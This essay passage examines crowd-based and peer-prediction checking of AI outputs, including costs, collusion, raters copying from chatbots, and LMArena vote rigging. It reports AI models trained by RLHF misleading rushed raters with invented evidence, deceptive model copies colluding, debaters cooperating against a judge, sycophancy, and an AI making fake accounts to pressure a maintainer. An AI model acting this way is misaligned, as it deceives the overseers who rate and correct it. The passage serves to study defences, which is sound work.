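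The project was also unusually easy to split up. Participants could work on a few questions without understanding the rest, and a method that failed on hard questions might still settle thousands of easy ones. Trying every possible operation on sets of up to four elements answered 62 per cent of the questions. The hardest question took several months and over 4,000 lines of Lean.

To let anyone contribute safely, the project still needed a small group of experts to maintain the system that checked contributions. The organisers had to check that each formal statement was the one they meant to prove. They also banned commands that would have made Lean trust outside software, partly to stop AI tools from submitting proofs that exploited a loophole. To save computing time, the project proved about 600,000 results in Lean and used other programs to work out the rest, so a mistake in those programs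 could have produced wrong answers.

### What a committee costs

Without a mechanical check, an organiser has to pay for repeated judgements. The fact-checkers averaged 25.2 ratings an hour. If they earn $15 an hour, about what Shi and colleagues advertised for their later study, one rating costs about 60 cents. With 5.5 ratings, each sentence costs:

5.5 × $15 / 25.2 ≈ $3.27

The organiser could pay people to check all 1,918 sentences, or only the 280 on which the AI was least certain:

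| Who decides | Hours of human work | Cost of human work | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | $0 | 87.7% |
| People on 280 sentences, AI on the rest | 61 | $917 | 89.3% |
| People on all 1,918 sentences | 419 | $6,279 | 80.6% |

Having people check only the uncertain sentences would cost $917 and correct about 30 more answers than it spoiled, or roughly $30 per net correction. That could be worth paying for medical advice but not for a chatbot's film trivia. Having people check everything would cost nearly seven times as much and give a worse result than using no people at all.

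The true cost would probably be higher. In later rounds, when raters saw only the less certain sentences and most raters also had AI output to read, they averaged about 14 ratings an hour. At that speed, the 280 sentences would cost about $1,600, or more than $50 for each extra correct answer. These figures leave out the website's fees, the gold questions and the cost of building the AI checker.

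### Why developers need specialist raters

A developer could instead pay fewer, better raters. A committee of 5.5 people at $15 an hour each costs $82.50 an hour. If one specialist could match the committee's 80.6 per cent working alone at the same speed, they would be worth hiring for anything less than that.

Jain and colleagues used trained people where errors would have done the most damage. One group of trained raters supplied the reference answers. A second skilled group completed a long tutorial on difficult cases, then wrote the examples used to train the AI checker. Software rejected any example with a missing citation or a quote that didn't match its source. The researchers screened the crowd in the experiments only for basic competence.

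Specialists become more important as AI improves, because a rater who is less accurate than the AI will reject the AI's correct answers more often than they catch its mistakes. Suppose the AI is right 87.7 per cent of the time, a committee is right 80.6 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right in 63 per cent of cases. A developer who treated the committee's answers as correct would conclude that the AI was only 73 per cent accurate. If the AI improved to 95 per cent and the committee stayed the same, the AI would be right in 82 per cent of their disagreements, so training it on the committee's answers would mostly teach it the committee's mistakes.

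This argument applies only where specialists are more accurate. People with no special training did better than the AI at judging whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction. Specialists also have no better claim than anyone else to know what the public wants.

Specialists can also share errors, since many learned from the same teachers and textbooks. When the inventors of the surprisingly popular rule asked art professionals to estimate the prices of contemporary works, most guessed too low, perhaps because a low price is a safe guess for a work they don't recognise. Taking the majority view made the bias worse.

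## How could players, bots or the AI itself corrupt the crowd?

Most methods for pooling judgements assume that people are trying to give the right answer, but players may agree on an easy answer or get their answers from a chatbot. One person or program may run many fake accounts to outvote real people. The AI under review may also learn which mistakes its raters tend to miss. Organisers have defences against all of these problems, but most of the defences take up experts' time or drive away some honest players.

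### Cheating in the ESP Game

In the ESP Game, two strangers scored points when they typed the same word for a picture. The obvious way to cheat was *collusion*, which means coordinating to earn rewards for answers that don't reflect honest judgement. Partners who agreed to type "a" for every picture would have scored quickly and produced worthless labels.

In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, von Ahn and Dabbish describe several defences for their game. The server paired players at random and refused to pair two players with the same internet address. It also started new games only every 30 seconds, so that friends couldn't get paired by logging in together. If 5 per cent of players had agreed to type "a", only one pair in 400 would consist of two cheats (0.05 × 0.05). The designers could also require several pairs to match on a word before it became a label. With a threshold of three,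 the chance that three randomly chosen pairs all consisted of cheats would be one in 64 million.

Players also couldn't use words that earlier pairs had matched on for the same picture. This ban was mainly meant to get more specific labels, but the designers suggested extending it to a pair's whole session, so that players who had agreed to type "a" could match on it only once. If players everywhere suddenly began matching much faster, the server could replace their partners with recordings of earlier games, in which nobody had typed the agreed word. Games like this can also include test images with known labels, similar to gold questions.

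In the first four months, 13,630 people produced about 1.27 million labels. Fifteen people who hadn't played reviewed the labels of 20 pictures and thought only 1.7 per cent were unrelated to the picture. The sample was small, but it showed no sign of widespread cheating. The designers also thought some cheating was acceptable, because a few meaningless labels do little harm to an image search. An overseer looking for a rare, dangerous output could tolerate less cheating.

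Honest players caused a different problem by choosing obvious words. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic point out that a program can often predict the next label from a picture's existing labels. If "sky" and "cloud" are on the banned list, for example, "blue" is a good guess. Their program matched its human partner on 69 per cent of the pictures without looking at them.

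Random pairing works against collusion because strangers can't easily agree on a strategy without communicating. It is a weaker defence against AI players, since two copies of the same model may independently choose the same strategy.

### Paying people for agreement

*Peer prediction* methods reward an answer by comparing it with other people's answers when no reference answer exists. Suppose two raters separately mark the same AI answers as "fine" or "flawed", and a rater who checks carefully is always right. The simplest scheme, like the ESP Game, gives one point for each match. Two careful raters would match every time, but so would two raters who mark everything "fine" without reading it.

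In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a way to remove this advantage. A program measures how often two raters match on the same answer, then subtracts how often one rater's mark for one answer matches the other's mark for a different answer. Two careful raters match on different answers with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, so they score 1 − 0.68, or 0.32. Raters who always say "fine" match just as often on different answers as on the same one, so they score zero.

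| What the two raters do | Points for matching | Points after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Both check carefully | 1.00 | 1.00 − 0.68 = 0.32 |
| One checks and the other always says "fine" | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 |
| Both always say "fine" | 1.00 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |
| Both call long answers "fine" and short ones "flawed" | 1.00 | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 |

The last row shows that if half the answers are long, two raters who look only at length earn more than two who judge quality. The method therefore assumes that raters have nothing easier than quality to agree on. It also needs the organiser to randomly assign each rater many similar items to judge. The second row shows that a careful rater earns nothing for the extra effort when the other raters always say "fine".

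Rewarding raters for matching each other also discourages them from reporting a flaw that others will probably miss. Suppose that when one rater finds a flaw, a second rater also finds it 30 per cent of the time. The first rater will then match the second 30 per cent of the time by reporting the flaw, but 70 per cent of the time by saying "fine".

The original form of peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, addresses this. It pays people according to how well their answer helps to predict someone else's. One version of the score is:

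points = log₂(chance of the other person's answer, given yours) − log₂(chance of the other person's answer)

For the rater who has found a flaw, the expected score for reporting it is:

0.3 × log₂(0.30 / 0.05) + 0.7 × log₂(0.70 / 0.95) ≈ 0.47

Saying "fine" would score about −0.12 on average. The honest report scores higher, even though the other rater will probably disagree, because it makes an unusual answer much easier to predict. A crowd needs this incentive for one player to report what most others have missed.

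But the organiser has to know these probabilities, and the raters have to believe them. Honesty is the best strategy only if the other raters are honest. If everyone else always says "fine", a rater who finds a flaw does best by saying "fine" as well.

### Using peer prediction to test AI models

With AI models, a program can estimate the probabilities. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used a small language model, the "expert", to estimate how likely a model was to give a certain answer. The expert made one estimate before reading a second model's answer and another after. The second model scored well if its answer made the first model's answer easier to predict. The idea is that someone who understands a hard problem can often predict others' mistakes, while someone who doesn't understand it can't predict the correct solution.

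The researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to favour answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert was about 60 times smaller and the retraining used no correct answers. Retraining with a small model that judged the answers directly worked less well. In other tests, such judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert.

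These results suggest that a weak overseer can get useful information by comparing strong models. But the correlation between scores and accuracy varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

Collusion is also a problem. In one test, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of a model and told some of them to deceive. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. A smaller expert was harder to fool, but the researchers acknowledge that their mathematical guarantee covers only a model that deceives alone. A developer who compared several copies of one model would therefore have good reason to worry that they might deceive together.

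*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) takes a simpler approach, in which models rank one another's unnamed answers. However, removing the names may not hide which model wrote each answer, as researchers showed on a leaderboard where people are the judges.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Crowd workers were using chatbots for paid tasks within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers asked to summarise medical abstracts on Mechanical Turk had used a language model. In a later study on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the share at about 30 per cent. They roughly halved it by asking people not to use AI and making the text harder to copy.

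More recent figures vary widely between websites. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gave the same short survey to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk. Its detection rules flagged 8 per cent of the Prolific group and 83.7 per cent of the Mechanical Turk group for using language models. About two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people. Everyone in both groups had an approval rate above 98 per cent from previous clients, so screening people by approval rate now achieves little.

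The samples were small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The low figure for Prolific is somewhat reassuring about the largest studies of human raters, which recruited there. But *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, since someone might paste a question into a translator.

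Raters who copy from the same chatbot make the same mistakes, even if copying gives each of them a better answer than they would have given alone. If at least five of nine raters copy the chatbot's answer, that answer wins the majority vote. At the copying rates estimated in 2023, this would happen in 14 to 40 per cent of committees, and at the recent Mechanical Turk rate in about 99 per cent. If the chatbot is also the model under review, its output is being checked against its own answers.

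Methods that reward agreement make this worse. Raters who copy the chatbot will agree with one another, so a program that estimates reliability from agreement may give them more weight. Like answer length in the earlier payoff table, the chatbot's opinion would give raters an easy way to match one another without checking the answer.

AI agents can now complete surveys on their own. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that attention checks were designed to catch careless people, but language models reliably follow the instructions in them. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. For *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), researchers ran nine agents 40 times each through a survey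 they had also given to 3,242 people.

People have less reason to use such agents in an unpaid game than in a paid survey, but they still have some. They have long used bots to collect rewards in commercial games, and they would use the same bots on a checking task inside one of those games.

### Rigged votes on LMArena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. AI companies care about the ranking, and Arena's business has grown quickly. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports annualised revenue of $100 million from Arena's paid evaluation service.

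Votes that rank AI models are fair only if voters can't tell which model they are voting for. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker could identify a chosen model from its answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy. In a simulation based on past votes, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 dishonest votes. Because the website randomly picks which models answer each prompt, the attacker would have to enter about 206,000 prompts to get that many chances to vote.

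Without any defences, such an attack would cost only about $440. The website already had some, including bot detection and limits on how often people could vote, and its developers worked with the researchers to add more. They knew of no real attack at the time. One proposed defence was to ignore votes on prompts that someone had used before, so an attacker would need new prompts, at about $2.20 each. The 206,000 prompts would then cost around $450,000.

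*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. The website calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the target model's rank. In simulations using about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes improved a model's rank.

### Honest votes, selected results

A company can also gain an advantage even when every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

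Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but each one's score has a typical random error of five points. If the company picks the version with the highest score, it will be choosing by luck, and that score will be about ten points too high on average.

Arena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the boost would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since many of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena is right that new votes correct a lucky score, but a company can get a lot of publicity before those votes arrive.

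Singh and colleagues wanted the website to publish every result and limit private tests to about three versions at a time. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rules as of April 2026 still let companies test several versions privately. If a company later releases one, the website marks that version's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

Collecting fresh votes doesn't stop companies from training on them, which is another problem Singh and colleagues raise. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the website's data. In their experiment, a model trained mostly on such data won 49.9 per cent of its comparisons on a related test, up from 23.5 per cent without that data. Arena objected that this test used an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so the result may not apply to the live leaderboard. But if training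 does teach a model what voters like, more votes from the same people will keep its rank high, even if its answers are no more accurate.

### When training rewards approval

Developers train many chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. This encourages correct answers only as far as people can recognise them.

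Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when people have little time to check a model's answers. They trained models on questions about long texts and on programming tasks, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. People approved more of the models' answers after the training, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

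The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write programs that were harder to read, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. Foldit players similarly exploited the game's energy formula. The developers could correct that formula, but the weaknesses of human raters are much harder to correct.

More raters might not help either. If people had accepted 40 per cent of a model's wrong answers before it was trained, a rise of 24 points would mean they accepted 64 per cent afterwards. When raters are wrong more than half the time, adding more of them makes a majority vote less reliable. Peer prediction may do better. Qiu and colleagues tested it on one of the models from this study and found that small expert models were effective at identifying its deceptive answers.

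The same problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

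OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Ratings from a much larger group had helped cause the problem those testers noticed. A developer who wants to know whether players can catch an AI's mistakes should therefore be careful about training the AI on those players' approval.

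### When the AI joins the crowd

An AI could also try to influence its raters directly. In a July 2026 test, an AI model made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

The damage fake accounts could do to a crowd project depends on how the organiser assigns the work. If players choose what to judge, three fake accounts can control a committee of five. If the organiser assigns players at random and in secret, an attacker needs a large share of all accounts. In a game with 10,000 real players, 2,500 fake accounts would make up a fifth of the total but hold a majority on only about 6 per cent of committees of five. Creating 2,500 accounts might be expensive for a person, but much less so for an AI that can operate them all itself.

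The Community Notes rule, which relies on agreement among people who usually disagree, makes it harder for a one-sided group to take over. But it infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so a patient attacker could run accounts that appear to be on opposing sides.

AI systems could also collude in debates. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the simple form of debate they studied assumes debaters will really argue against each other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) explains that when rewards are not zero-sum, so one debater's gain is not the other's loss, the debaters have a reason to cooperate at the expense of accuracy. For example, two copies of a model might each ignore the other's most serious error and argue about minor ones, which would still look like a real disagreement to the judge.

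A debater that never lies may still influence the judge in ways the rules don't control. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can win honestly while choosing its arguments to affect what else the judge learns.

### What the defences cost

| Threat | Defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Players agree on an answer in advance | Secret, random assignment | Players can't choose their topics or work in teams |
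| Raters share a shortcut, such as judging by length | Gold questions and expert audits | Expert time |
| Raters copy from a chatbot | Limits on copying, and monitoring of how people work | Less privacy, and false accusations |
| One operator runs many accounts | Identity checks and limits on votes | Less privacy, and fewer players |
| Companies publish only their best results | A rule that every result becomes public | Less freedom to test unfinished models |
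| An AI learns to please its raters | Separate raters whose judgements never train it | The developer pays for two groups |
| AI debaters cooperate | Opposed rewards, and tests with planted flaws | Someone has to know the flaws already |

Identity checks are probably the best defence against fake accounts, but honest visitors may not want to show a passport to play a puzzle. Even a simple login could change who takes part and how they behave. Identity checks also can't prove that the account holder did the work. Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", but a verified participant can still paste a question into a chatbot.

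Secret assignment costs the organiser little money, but it stops players from working in teams, as they did in Foldit, until they have submitted their own answers.

Expert audits can make cheating unprofitable even if they cover only a small sample. Suppose a rater saves 50 cents' worth of time by not checking an answer, but loses $25 in unpaid earnings if the organiser finds out. Cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught is above:

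0.50 / 25 = 2 per cent

An expert usually sees only whether a rating is right or wrong. If a rater copies from a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time, only one copied rating in ten will look suspicious. Experts would then have to review about 2,000 of every 10,000 ratings, compared with about 200 if they always recognised cheating. Honest people would also sometimes lose their earnings over ordinary mistakes.

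The threat of losing money or status deters cheats only if they can't open another account, so audits depend partly on identity checks. Audits also require experts who can tell whether a rating is right. Without those experts, the organiser could investigate only how a rater had worked.
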